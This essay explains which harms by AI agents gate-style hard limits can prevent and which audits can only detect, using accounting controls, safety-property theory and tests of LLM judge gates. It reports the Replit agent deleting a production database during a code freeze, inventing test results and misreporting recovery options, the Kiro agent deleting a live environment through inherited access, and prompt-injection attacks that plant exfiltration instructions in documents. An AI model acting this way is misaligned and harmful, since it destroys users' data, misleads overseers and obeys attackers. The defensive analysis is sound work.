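# Which harms by AI agents can be prevented, which can only be detected, and which can be neither

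## Agents, their failures and the controls around them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. Businesses already use agents to write and run code, answer customers, process documents and pay for things. An agent's mistake can delete a file or move money out of an account, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that a reader can ignore. People who deploy agents therefore put controls around them. Some controls stop an action before it takes effect and others find the damage afterwards, but some damage may be neither prevented nor detected.

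Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a basic loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model itself only produces output, usually text. Ordinary software around it, which they call the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in. A *tool call* is an output that makes a structured request, such as to run a database command or send an email. Whether the request succeeds depends on *permissions*, the rules a database, file system or bank uses to determine what each account may do. An agent works under an account and can do whatever that account may do. A *log* is the record that the harness or the tool keeps of the calls and their results. The harness can also hold a call until a person approves it.

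An agent's *configuration* consists of its permissions, tools, approval steps, logs and backups, and it matters at least as much here as the choice of model. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied several hundred documented incidents and concluded that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the configuration. The same model given the same task can wipe a scratch copy in one deployment and a company's customer records in another.

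This section distinguishes four terms that are often confused. A *failure* is a departure from what the agent should have done. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, so an unauthorised command is a failure even if it does no damage. A *harm* is a loss to a real party. An *incident* is a reported event in which a deployed agent failed and somebody bore the consequences. A *demonstrated weakness* is a finding that an agent could do harm, usually from a test in which researchers made one do so.

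The last of these is easy to mistake for evidence of actual loss. Microsoft catalogued agent failure modes using attacks by its own testers and interviews with practitioners, which is good evidence of what can happen but not of how often. Wang and colleagues wanted to study actual events, so they excluded research findings that involved no deployed system and cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm.

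### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing it in plain language, a practice known as vibe coding. Its agent writes the code, runs it and works on the app's database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, spent nine days building an app with it. The public record is mostly his posts and screenshots, so the known sequence of events relies largely on his account.

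According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin at first called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan. By July 18 he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code works.

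Lemkin had by then declared a code freeze. In a software company a freeze is a period in which nobody changes the live system, and engineers can enforce it by blocking changes. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions typed to the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of them: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr, in its own account, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. (The Register quotes the same figure straight after a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is not quite clear what all eleven were about.)

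The second factor was that Replit at the time used a single database for development and production. Developers normally keep a development database for experiments and a separate production database for live data, and SaaStr admits that it had never thought a shared one possible. Because the database was shared, an agent session meant for building and testing could write to, and delete, the real business's records.

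According to SaaStr, the agent's database queries came back empty, and it responded by running destructive commands against live data. The commands deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss afterwards and asked the agent about it. The agent confirmed that it had run the commands without permission and said it had "panicked". That explanation deserves little weight, because a language model asked for a reason will generate one, and nothing in the record shows that this one describes the cause.

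The agent also gave Lemkin a false account of the damage. It wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database and that all versions were gone. On July 19 Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr describes the episode as an attempt at concealment but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. That would be enough to explain the wrong answer about recovery, but not the invented test results. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin left open whether the agent made up the answer or lacked information about the options.

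The flaw that exposed the data probably also allowed the rollback to restore it. Development and production shared one database, so the development environment included the live records, and according to the guide, a rollback affects that whole environment.

Secondary records of the event are less accurate. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists permanent data loss among the reasons for its classification, though the harm was repaired. Anyone relying on that entry alone would classify the harm as irreparable.

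### Preventive and detective controls

Accountants faced a version of this problem half a century earlier, when computers took over bookkeeping. *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), a manual from the accounting firm Touche Ross, observes that programs were replacing manual approval with authorisation written into their logic, so one entry could set off a chain of transactions that nobody reviewed. The manual recommends both preventive controls, which keep errors and unauthorised transactions from occurring, and detective controls, which find errors, locate their causes, help people correct them and show where to prevent the next ones. It argues that both are necessary because preventing every error is neither practical nor feasible. It also says that no control should cost more than the consequences it is meant to avoid.

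*A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research* (Vasarhelyi, 1980) credits a 1976 work by Mair, Wood and Davis with what became the standard division of controls into preventive, detective and corrective. *IT Controls* (Yao, 2015), a set of course slides, still uses this division and describes corrective controls as the actions that follow detection. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (GAO, 2025), the rulebook for US federal agencies, now places more emphasis on preventive controls.

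Vasarhelyi also reproduces a formula that the accounting researcher Cushing had published in 1974 and that makes the value of a check calculable. Take one type of error. Let R₀ be the chance that a record is free of it before the check, and R₁ the chance afterwards. Then

R₁ = R₀·s + R₀·(1 − s)·d + (1 − R₀)·e·c

Here s is the chance that the check stays silent on a correct record, and e is the chance that it flags a wrong one. The chance that someone then repairs a flagged error is c, and d is the chance that someone recognises a false alarm and leaves the correct record alone. With invented figures of R₀ = 0.95, s = 0.99, d = 0.5, and e and c both 0.9, R₁ is about 0.986, so wrong records fall from 50 in a thousand to about 14. Both e and s also apply to checks on agents' actions. The share of harmful actions that a check lets through, 1 − e, is its *miss rate*, and the share of legitimate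 actions that it stops, 1 − s, is its *false-block rate*.

Such figures hold for one check against one type of error. Vasarhelyi argues that the more narrowly a control targets a particular error, the more likely it is to be useless against others. Comparing the totals of a batch of entries catches a mistyped amount but misses two colluding clerks, while dividing duties between clerks does the opposite. One also cannot simply multiply the probabilities of several checks together. Another researcher, Bodnar, questioned this in 1975 because it assumes that the checks fail independently, and collusion defeats several at once. Lemkin faced this kind of dependence because the agent that had deleted the data was also his source on whether he could get it back.

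In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. In the classic version, they multiply the three scores and rank the failures by the product. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI, covering failures in components, in the conduct of an agent and in the behaviour of whole networks of agents. Analysts using their version identify what causes each failure, how someone could detect it and which controls could prevent it or limit its effects.

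Multiplying the ratings can give very different failures the same score. A failure with severity 10, frequency 2 and detection difficulty 3 scores 60, and so does one with severity 2, frequency 10 and detection difficulty 3, though the first may ruin a company and the second may only be a minor nuisance. The score also doesn't show whether anything could have prevented the failure, which is more useful for someone setting up an agent to know.

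### Three tiers of harm

For agents, the preventive control is a *hard limit*, a check outside the model that the agent cannot waive and that stops an action before it takes effect. A *gate* is the component that allows or blocks each proposed action. The detective control is an *audit*, any review of logs, outputs or outcomes after the agent has acted.

Harms fall into three tiers. The first contains preventable harms, which a hard limit can stop while still letting the agent do its legitimate task. Without that condition, every harm would count as preventable, because switching the agent off would stop it. The second tier contains harms that no such limit stops but that an audit can find, whether or not anyone can then repair the damage. The third contains harms that no usable limit stops and no feasible audit finds. How much of the harm that agents do lies in each tier? If any lies in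 the third, how should that affect a decision to deploy?

The Replit case shows why harms should be classified individually rather than by incident. Blocking writes to live data would have prevented the deletion while leaving the agent free to build the app, so the deletion belongs in the first tier. The invented test results belong in the second, because database permissions don't affect whether a report is true, but someone can check it by rerunning the test. The rollback was a corrective control that made the deletion repairable but did not prevent or detect either harm.

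### Why a typed instruction is not a hard limit

Lemkin's freeze was worded as a hard limit, but a rule of this kind only makes some of the model's outputs less likely. People who set up agents still write such rules and count them as protection. The rule's text enters the model's input along with everything else there, such as the earlier conversation, the code and the results of the last query, and the model generates its next output from all of it. If the model still outputs a delete command, the harness passes it on and the database checks whether the account may delete. In Lemkin's project the account had that permission, and nothing between the model and the data enforced the freeze.

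Repeating the rule in capitals may make the agent more likely to obey it, but adds nothing that can block a forbidden action. On July 20 Lemkin tried another code freeze, and The Register reports that the agent broke it seconds after he posted that such freezes were unenforceable.

Even a small chance of failure per action also adds up over a long task. Suppose an instruction reduces the chance of a forbidden command to one in a thousand per action and, for simplicity, that the actions are independent. Over a thousand actions, the chance of at least one forbidden command is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A more obedient model lowers the rate per action, which is valuable, but nobody can determine that rate from the wording of the instruction.

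Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. They argue that written rules must become permissions and independent gates "that the agent cannot waive". For example, the prompt instruction "Ask before you delete anything" becomes a gate when the harness holds every delete command until a person approves it.

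After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode amounted to an enforceable freeze. Separating the databases is a stronger measure because a delete command aimed at production fails regardless of what the model has read. Replit now states in its documentation that its agent cannot modify the production database and, for most apps, can view live data only through a read-only copy.

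However, this limit does not cover every case. When a user publishes an app, structural changes the agent made in the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, so the protection then depends on the user reading the warning properly. The restriction also applies to the production database that Replit manages, but an app may use an outside database that its owner has connected.

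A check is a hard limit only if the agent cannot waive it, and that depends on the agent's own access. Wang and colleagues recount a case at Amazon in which an agent called Kiro was assigned a bug to fix. Changes to the live system required sign-off by two people, but the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the sign-off. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. The sign-off was a real check in the deployment process, but it was not a hard limit for an agent with that access.

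## What a hard limit can prevent

A gate must be out of the agent's reach, receive the harmful action before it takes effect, identify it from the information available at that moment, and have the power to stop it. For some harms, no gate can meet all these conditions, however much the deployer spends. In the 1980s, computer scientists began working out which harms these are for ordinary programs, and a 2026 proof extends their results to agents that use tools.

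A gate can prevent a harm when all of the following hold:

1. The harmful action passes through the gate before it takes effect.
2. The gate can work out that the action is forbidden from the action itself, the record of earlier actions and any facts it can look up at that moment.
3. The violation is complete after a finite sequence of actions, so that it occurs at a definite step.
4. The gate has the power to block that step.
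5. Legitimate work goes through untouched.

Theory also supports the first tier's requirement about legitimate work. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider pointed out that ruling out more behaviour never violates a policy that a monitor can enforce. Enforcing a stricter policy therefore also enforces every looser one it implies, and the strictest policy permits nothing at all.

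The theory is about policies rather than harms themselves. A policy is a rule about which sequences of actions are acceptable. A harm is preventable if some enforceable policy rules it out and still lets the agent do its job.

### Safety properties

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, modelled a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the runs that comply. A *safety property* is a rule that some bad thing never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with how dangerous the bad thing is. Let σ be a run, σᵢ its first i states and P the property. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in P,

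there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

Every run that breaks the rule reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which nothing can put it right. For example, if the rule is to serve requests in order of arrival, a program breaks it by serving a later request ahead of an earlier one, and nothing it does afterward can repair the order.

A *liveness property* is a rule that some good thing eventually happens, and no finite beginning puts it out of reach. "Every request eventually receives service" is one. A customer who has waited a year has not yet been refused, because the service may still come tomorrow. (Alpern and Schneider add a footnote from Cicero: "While there's life there's hope.")

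They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction "pay this invoice once, to the account printed on it" has both parts. A gate can enforce the safety part, which forbids paying any other account or paying twice, but not the liveness part, which requires the agent to pay at some point.

Schneider's later paper explains why. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy, which is how firewalls and most operating-system protections work. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far. It cannot compare the run with other runs the program might have had, so it cannot enforce policies about properties that no single log can reveal. It cannot allow a violation on the grounds that later steps would make up for it, since the program might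 stop before reaching them. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy meeting these requirements is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file. The program may do anything until its first read, and after that the monitor stops it if it tries to send a message. The ban is crude because it blocks harmless messages as well as leaks.

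### Controllable and observable actions

Schneider's result runs in one direction only. Everything such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but some safety properties are beyond it. He gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation has a definite moment, when the limit runs out, but a monitor cannot stop time. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, since a halted program takes no steps. (The person waiting is no better off.)

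*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can register but not prevent. Clock ticks and failures are only observable.

They compare two policies. One forbids anyone from logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor registers the failure, counts ticks and refuses logins until enough have passed. It can't control the failure or the clock, but it controls logins, which are the actions that would break the rule.

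The other policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies because a delivery could come before the next tick, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. If the next tick comes first, it breaks the rule, and the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it, because it cannot stop the tick.

Basin and colleagues give three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. Every violation must be beyond repair at some step that the monitor could have blocked. A program must be able to decide, from the beginning of a run, whether the run can still comply. A system that has not yet done anything must count as compliant.

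Whether an action is controllable depends on where the gate is. A gate between the agent and the bank can control a transfer, but software that reads the bank's notifications afterwards can only observe it. Another of the paper's examples is an administrator changing someone's permissions, which most parts of a system can observe but not veto. The Kiro incident depended on permissions of this kind.

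### Ray's theorem for agents that use tools

An agent's actions carry data, such as amounts and addresses, and many of them affect the outside world irreversibly. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out the theory for this setting. Ray's gate receives each proposed action and the history of actions that have already taken effect, then allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. It may also consult an *oracle*, an idealised source that always answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions correctly.

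Ray calls a gate *sound* if no stream of proposed actions can get a violation past it, and *transparent* if it never blocks or alters an action in a compliant stream. A history is good if it can still be extended into a compliant run. Theorem 1 covers gates with a fixed set of states, a few data registers, and counters that they can keep separately for each recipient or account. For any policy that some run can satisfy, such a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and a mechanism of the same kind can recognise the good histories. If the gate can be any computer program, the second condition becomes that some program can decide which histories are good.

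One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the mechanism for recognising good histories alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would turn a good history into a bad one. The gate is sound because an agent can't violate a safety property without producing a bad history, and transparent because a compliant stream of actions never produces one.

The other half shows that no gate can be both sound and transparent if the policy is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a policy, although every finite beginning of that sequence is also the beginning of a compliant one. If the agent proposes the forbidden sequence one action at a time, a transparent gate has to allow each action, because the history up to and including it could still belong to a compliant sequence. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, so it is not sound. Ray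 shows that randomising the gate's decisions or substituting one action for another does not change this result.

Soundness holds for every possible stream of proposals, including those from an agent that has misread its task, keeps retrying or follows instructions planted by an attacker. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so a gate, unlike a typed instruction, does not depend on the model's compliance. However, the guarantee covers only the policy as written, and holds only as long as the oracle's answers are right.

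### Three policies for a payments assistant

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user. It works under three rules: it may not email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, it may not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, and it may not send anything after the user revokes its access.

Suppose transfers to any one recipient are capped at 1,000 a day, and the agent proposes payments of 400, 500 and 200 to the same recipient on one day. The gate keeps a running total and allows a payment only if it would not bring the total above 1,000. The first two payments bring the total to 900, so both go through. The third would bring it to 1,100, so the gate blocks it. The blocked payment does not count toward the total, so a later payment of 100 that day would still go through.

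The arithmetic is simple, but the limit holds only if two other conditions are met. The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot influence, or the agent could record today's payment under tomorrow's date. The gate also has to finish with one payment before it checks the next. If two payments of 100 arrived together and the gate compared each with the total of 900, it would pass both and the day would end at 1,100. For a similar reason, *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) requires that no relevant change can occur between the final check and the action.

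The cap applies to each recipient separately, so an agent could send 1,000 to each of fifty recipients in a day without breaking it. To limit the total, the owner needs another counter that covers all transfers. Adding one is easy because, as Schneider noted, monitors used together enforce all of their policies at once.

The gate can enforce revocation with a single flag. When the user revokes access, the flag is set and the gate refuses every send from then on. An email sent a second before that does not break the revocation rule. This rule has the same structure as Basin and colleagues' login rule, because the gate cannot control when the user revokes access but can control what the agent sends afterwards.

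The rule on personal data also has the right form, since the violation happens at the moment of sending. Software can check the recipient against a list exactly, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and Ray's theorem covers that part only by assuming an oracle. A real deployment uses a detector that sometimes errs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such a detector's answers as probabilities. The owner could avoid the judgement by blocking all email to unlisted addresses. That would also block harmless replies to new customers, and whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent is for.

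Sometimes even the content of an action is not enough to decide whether to block it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes an agent whose user wants a summary of a supplier's document by email. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to send an email. The paper's monitor, FORGE, records which earlier inputs may have influenced each action. It blocks an outgoing email that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, but allows one that depends only on a public document. This is much more selective than Schneider's ban on all sending after a file read, but the gate needs an accurate record of what influenced each action.

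An owner can also write a rule that never blocks anything. Ray proves that if a rule language is rich enough, no program can determine for every set of rules whether that set would ever block an action. Two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero are enough to make a language this rich. A program can check simpler rules, whose counters only rise and which compare each counter with a fixed number. The cap and the revocation rule are both simple in this way.

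### Harms of omission

Suppose the owner now adds the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Ray proves that no gate can enforce this rule. Even if a payment has gone unconfirmed for a month, the confirmation may still arrive, so no finite history is enough to establish a violation.

If the gate blocks the first payment, it stops an agent that would have gone on to obtain the confirmation, as the rule requires. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money is already gone and there is nothing left to block. Older theory describes a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, that can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray points out that this assumes the payment can wait. It also doesn't help if the confirmation is a receipt, which the payee will issue only after the money arrives.

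A deadline changes the result only partly. "A confirmation must follow within 24 hours" is a safety property, because once 24 hours have passed after a payment without a confirmation, nothing later can undo the violation. But the passage of time completes the violation, as with the delivery rule above. The software can report the breach as soon as the deadline passes, but it cannot make the payee confirm, so a missed confirmation is a second-tier harm. The owner can still enforce a consequence. A gate can refuse all further payments to that payee while a confirmation is overdue, because it controls those payments. This limits further losses but does not reverse the first one.

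A gate can't prevent harms of omission, because it works by refusing actions and an omission gives it nothing to refuse. An agent may never answer a complaint, fail to renew a security certificate or leave a warning unread. Alpern and Schneider's definition has the same limit, since a safety property can't require that something eventually happen. Another program can sometimes do the missing work, such as a scheduled backup that runs whether or not the agent starts one. This is good engineering, but it replaces the agent for that job rather than limiting it.

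Some omissions become preventable when a later action depends on the missing step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a recorded run. An agent was processing dashcam video to pick out moving objects for a self-driving system. It estimated the camera's own motion, skipped the required validation of that estimate and passed it to the next tool. Each call looked acceptable by itself, and the final output passed its format check. The omission itself is not an action that a gate can block, but "no tool may use an estimate before validation" is a safety property, and a monitor that remembers the earlier steps can block the use of the estimate. In line with the theory, the VIGIL system blocks a pending call when a precondition fails, but waits until the run ends to judge an obligation that a later step could still fulfil.

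An owner worried about an omission can therefore look for a later action that can be controlled. A gate can't force an agent to run the tests, but it can block the agent from publishing code that hasn't passed them.

### Actions that never reach the gate

All these theorems assume that every relevant action passes through the gate, which is often the weakest assumption in deployed systems. Schneider warned that his ban on sending works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

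Hard limits are more difficult to enforce when an agent can run code. Li and colleagues state that their monitor cannot observe behaviour inside an opaque script unless it surfaces as a tool call. The monitor receives one request, to run the script, but the script may delete files or contact a server. Bhadane and colleagues use the term "governance bypass" for commitments made through an ungoverned database edit, payment channel or override, and they exclude these from what their system guarantees to prevent.

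Their remedy is to keep the credentials away from the agent. A separate connector holds them and must get current clearance from the controller before it calls the payment system or database. An agent that bypasses the connector then has no credentials to use. A related remedy is to put the limit where the effect occurs. A database that blocks deletions from the agent's account also blocks them when they come from a script, whereas a filter on the agent's tool calls may miss what the script contains. Neither remedy protects a system that nobody connected to the controls, such as the outside databases that Replit's restriction doesn't cover.

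Information can also go out of date between a decision and its execution. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent is allowed to approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the money is sent, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but paying on that basis would now bypass the required review. Their controller records the facts behind each approval, cancels the approval if one of them changes, and checks again immediately before payment. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how much it would help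 in a real business.

Even a gate with complete and current records cannot check whether a judgement is sound. Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that condenses three exceptions in a property-insurance application into "one material issue". Their controller can flag the contradiction because the three exceptions are on record. If the agent had reported all three but misjudged the risk, the controller would have found nothing wrong. Their design can send such a judgement to a human reviewer, but they do not claim that it can assess the judgement itself.

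### Kiro and the inherited role

The Amazon outage involving Kiro happened in December 2025. TechTarget dates the first public report to February 19, 2026, when the Financial Times cited anonymous company sources. One said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

Amazon disputed this the next day. It acknowledged one interruption, which affected a single service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 cloud regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result.

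The accounts also differ on the sign-off. Wang and colleagues write that the agent bypassed it, which suggests the check was in force. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, Amazon's cloud division treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. On that account, Kiro did not bypass the check, because the rule did not apply to the role it was using. This is the likelier reading, and it fits Amazon's statement to the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

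Most of the conditions for prevention were probably met. Deleting an environment is a definite step, and a cloud provider's permission system can refuse it. The fault was in the policy, which allowed that role to make the change alone. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their guarantee, because enforcing a policy correctly gives no protection if the policy permits an unsafe action. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But that request goes to the operator, whose permissions were too broad, and does not involve a second person.

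Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about blame, but the outage belongs in the first tier on either account. If a misconfigured role was the cause, a correctly configured one would have stopped the deletion. Fixing a bug seldom requires deleting a live environment, so the bug could still have been fixed under a rule that a second person must approve such deletions. The rule would guarantee only that a second person approved, and that person could have approved a bad plan.

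Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But an employer who gives an engineer broad access relies partly on the engineer's judgement about when to use it, and that judgement does not pass to an agent along with the access. Schneider cites the 1975 principle of *least privilege*, under which each user or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent fixing a bug would therefore have its own account, which could edit the code and propose a release but not delete the environment in which the service runs.

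## How well limits work in tests, and what they cost

The payments assistant's rule on personal data depends on a judgement that Ray's theorem leaves to an oracle. A real deployer has to use a *judge*, usually another language model, which reads the proposed email and scores how likely it is to break the rule. Judges make mistakes, so a gate that relies on one can't guarantee that it will prevent the harm. Experiments are needed to find out how much harm the gate stops and how much useful work it blocks.

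### Two kinds of error

The deployer picks a threshold, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, because fewer harmful actions get through, but raises the false-block rate, because the gate blocks more legitimate actions. At a threshold of zero, the gate blocks every action, so no harmful ones get through.

The miss rate is a share of harmful actions, while the false-block rate is a share of legitimate ones, so a gate with a low false-block rate can still block more legitimate actions than harmful ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 1% of them harmful, and the gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. It blocks 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the actions it blocks are legitimate.

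Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to this trade-off. Given fixed information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest false-block rate that any rule or combination of rules can achieve. If a judge already makes the best use of its information, the deployer can reduce both error rates only by giving it more information.

More information helps a judge model only if the model can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of their inputs contain planted instructions. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user, and the instruction behind the other came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have put it. Nobody can tell the two apart from the call alone. When Ray also showed the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call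 as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and scored both calls equally in the rest.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for a gate in commercial use. In auto mode, a language model checks risky commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and blocks or allows them. The first of its two stages gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Alone, it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The second stage takes longer to review the actions the first has flagged. With both stages, the gate blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

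Anthropic chose the second combination. Over 100 legitimate actions, a false-block rate of 0.4% gives about a one-in-three chance that any are blocked, whereas a rate of 8.5% would block eight or nine on average. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly classified the act as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

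### Reducing both errors at once

Vague rules cause some of the apparent trade-off between misses and false alarms. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested about two dozen models as gates on 2,643 synthetic tool calls labelled under 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules reduced misses on all 23 models available for the comparison and reduced false alarms on 21. One model's miss rate fell from 10.7% to 1.8%, and its false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of clean actions. Beno works for a vendor in this field and the calls were synthetic, so error rates in real use may well be higher. But it is hard to explain why both kinds of error fell unless the original rules were unclear.

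A gate may also lack information about what a command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks a coding agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrites a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested. The paper's gate first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the judge a short report of what changed. The report includes the overwritten file, so the judge has grounds to block the command. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

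This kind of rehearsal suits changes to files and databases, because software can copy them. It is much less useful for a payment or an email, which mainly affects somebody outside the sandbox.

### Errors over a long task

Misses add up over a long task, just as lapses in following a typed instruction do. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, b the gate's miss rate and H the number of actions in a task, which Ray calls an *episode*. Each action has a chance qb of being harmful and getting through. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one harm gets through is

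1 − (1 − qb)ᴴ

With q = 1%, b = 10% and H = 100, qb is 0.001, so the chance that a task includes at least one harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Without a gate, it would be 63%. To bring it down to 1%, the deployer would need a miss rate of about 1%.

Assuming that errors are independent has a limited effect on the result. Even if the errors are related, the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is 10% here. If misses cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, but each of those tasks contains several harms. A more serious problem is that the formula treats q as fixed, as if blocking one action had no effect on what the agent proposes next.

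### Calibration needs examples of harm

Ray compared 23 judges, from small open models to commercial ones, on 132 AgentDojo instructions, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a random attacker's goal above a random user task ranged from 66% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better. The judges were given only the instructions, so they might rank real actions differently if they also had the surrounding conversation.

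Ray then set each judge's threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses a set of known harmful examples to find a threshold that meets a target miss rate on average, provided that future harmful actions resemble the examples. With n examples and a target δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down to a whole number. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything.

At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 harmful examples at a time, and 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything with so few examples, so the result doesn't reflect the judges' quality. At a 10% target the calculation does give a threshold, but Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, still blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks while missing about 1% of the attackers' goals.

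For a 5% target, k reaches 1 at 19 examples. If the 5% has to cover a whole task of 100 actions, Ray's basic method divides the target by 100, and the deployer needs 1,999 examples. Calibrating on complete recorded tasks avoids the division but requires tasks that resemble future ones. Few deployers have 2,000 examples of an agent doing harm. Anthropic, which has far more traffic than most deployers, used 52 real examples to measure its gate.

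### What an agent does after a block

Ray tested a gate with a working agent by running 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions under each of three conditions. The agent, a small open model, handled banking, chat, travel and office work.

| Condition | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24% |
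| Stricter gate | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18% |

The stricter gate prevented most of the attacks, but it did so by stopping nearly four calls in five. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it stopped 85% of calls and reduced completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The lighter gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks without a gate, which is weak by current standards, so the trade-off may differ in size elsewhere.

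In a second experiment, Ray matched 389 runs with and without a gate. The stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may reflect ordinary variation, since the set-up did not repeat exactly from run to run. But a gate can also be expected to cause some of them, because after a block, the refusal is added to the agent's input alongside the task and often the planted instruction, and the agent may try another call that the judge happens to score lower.

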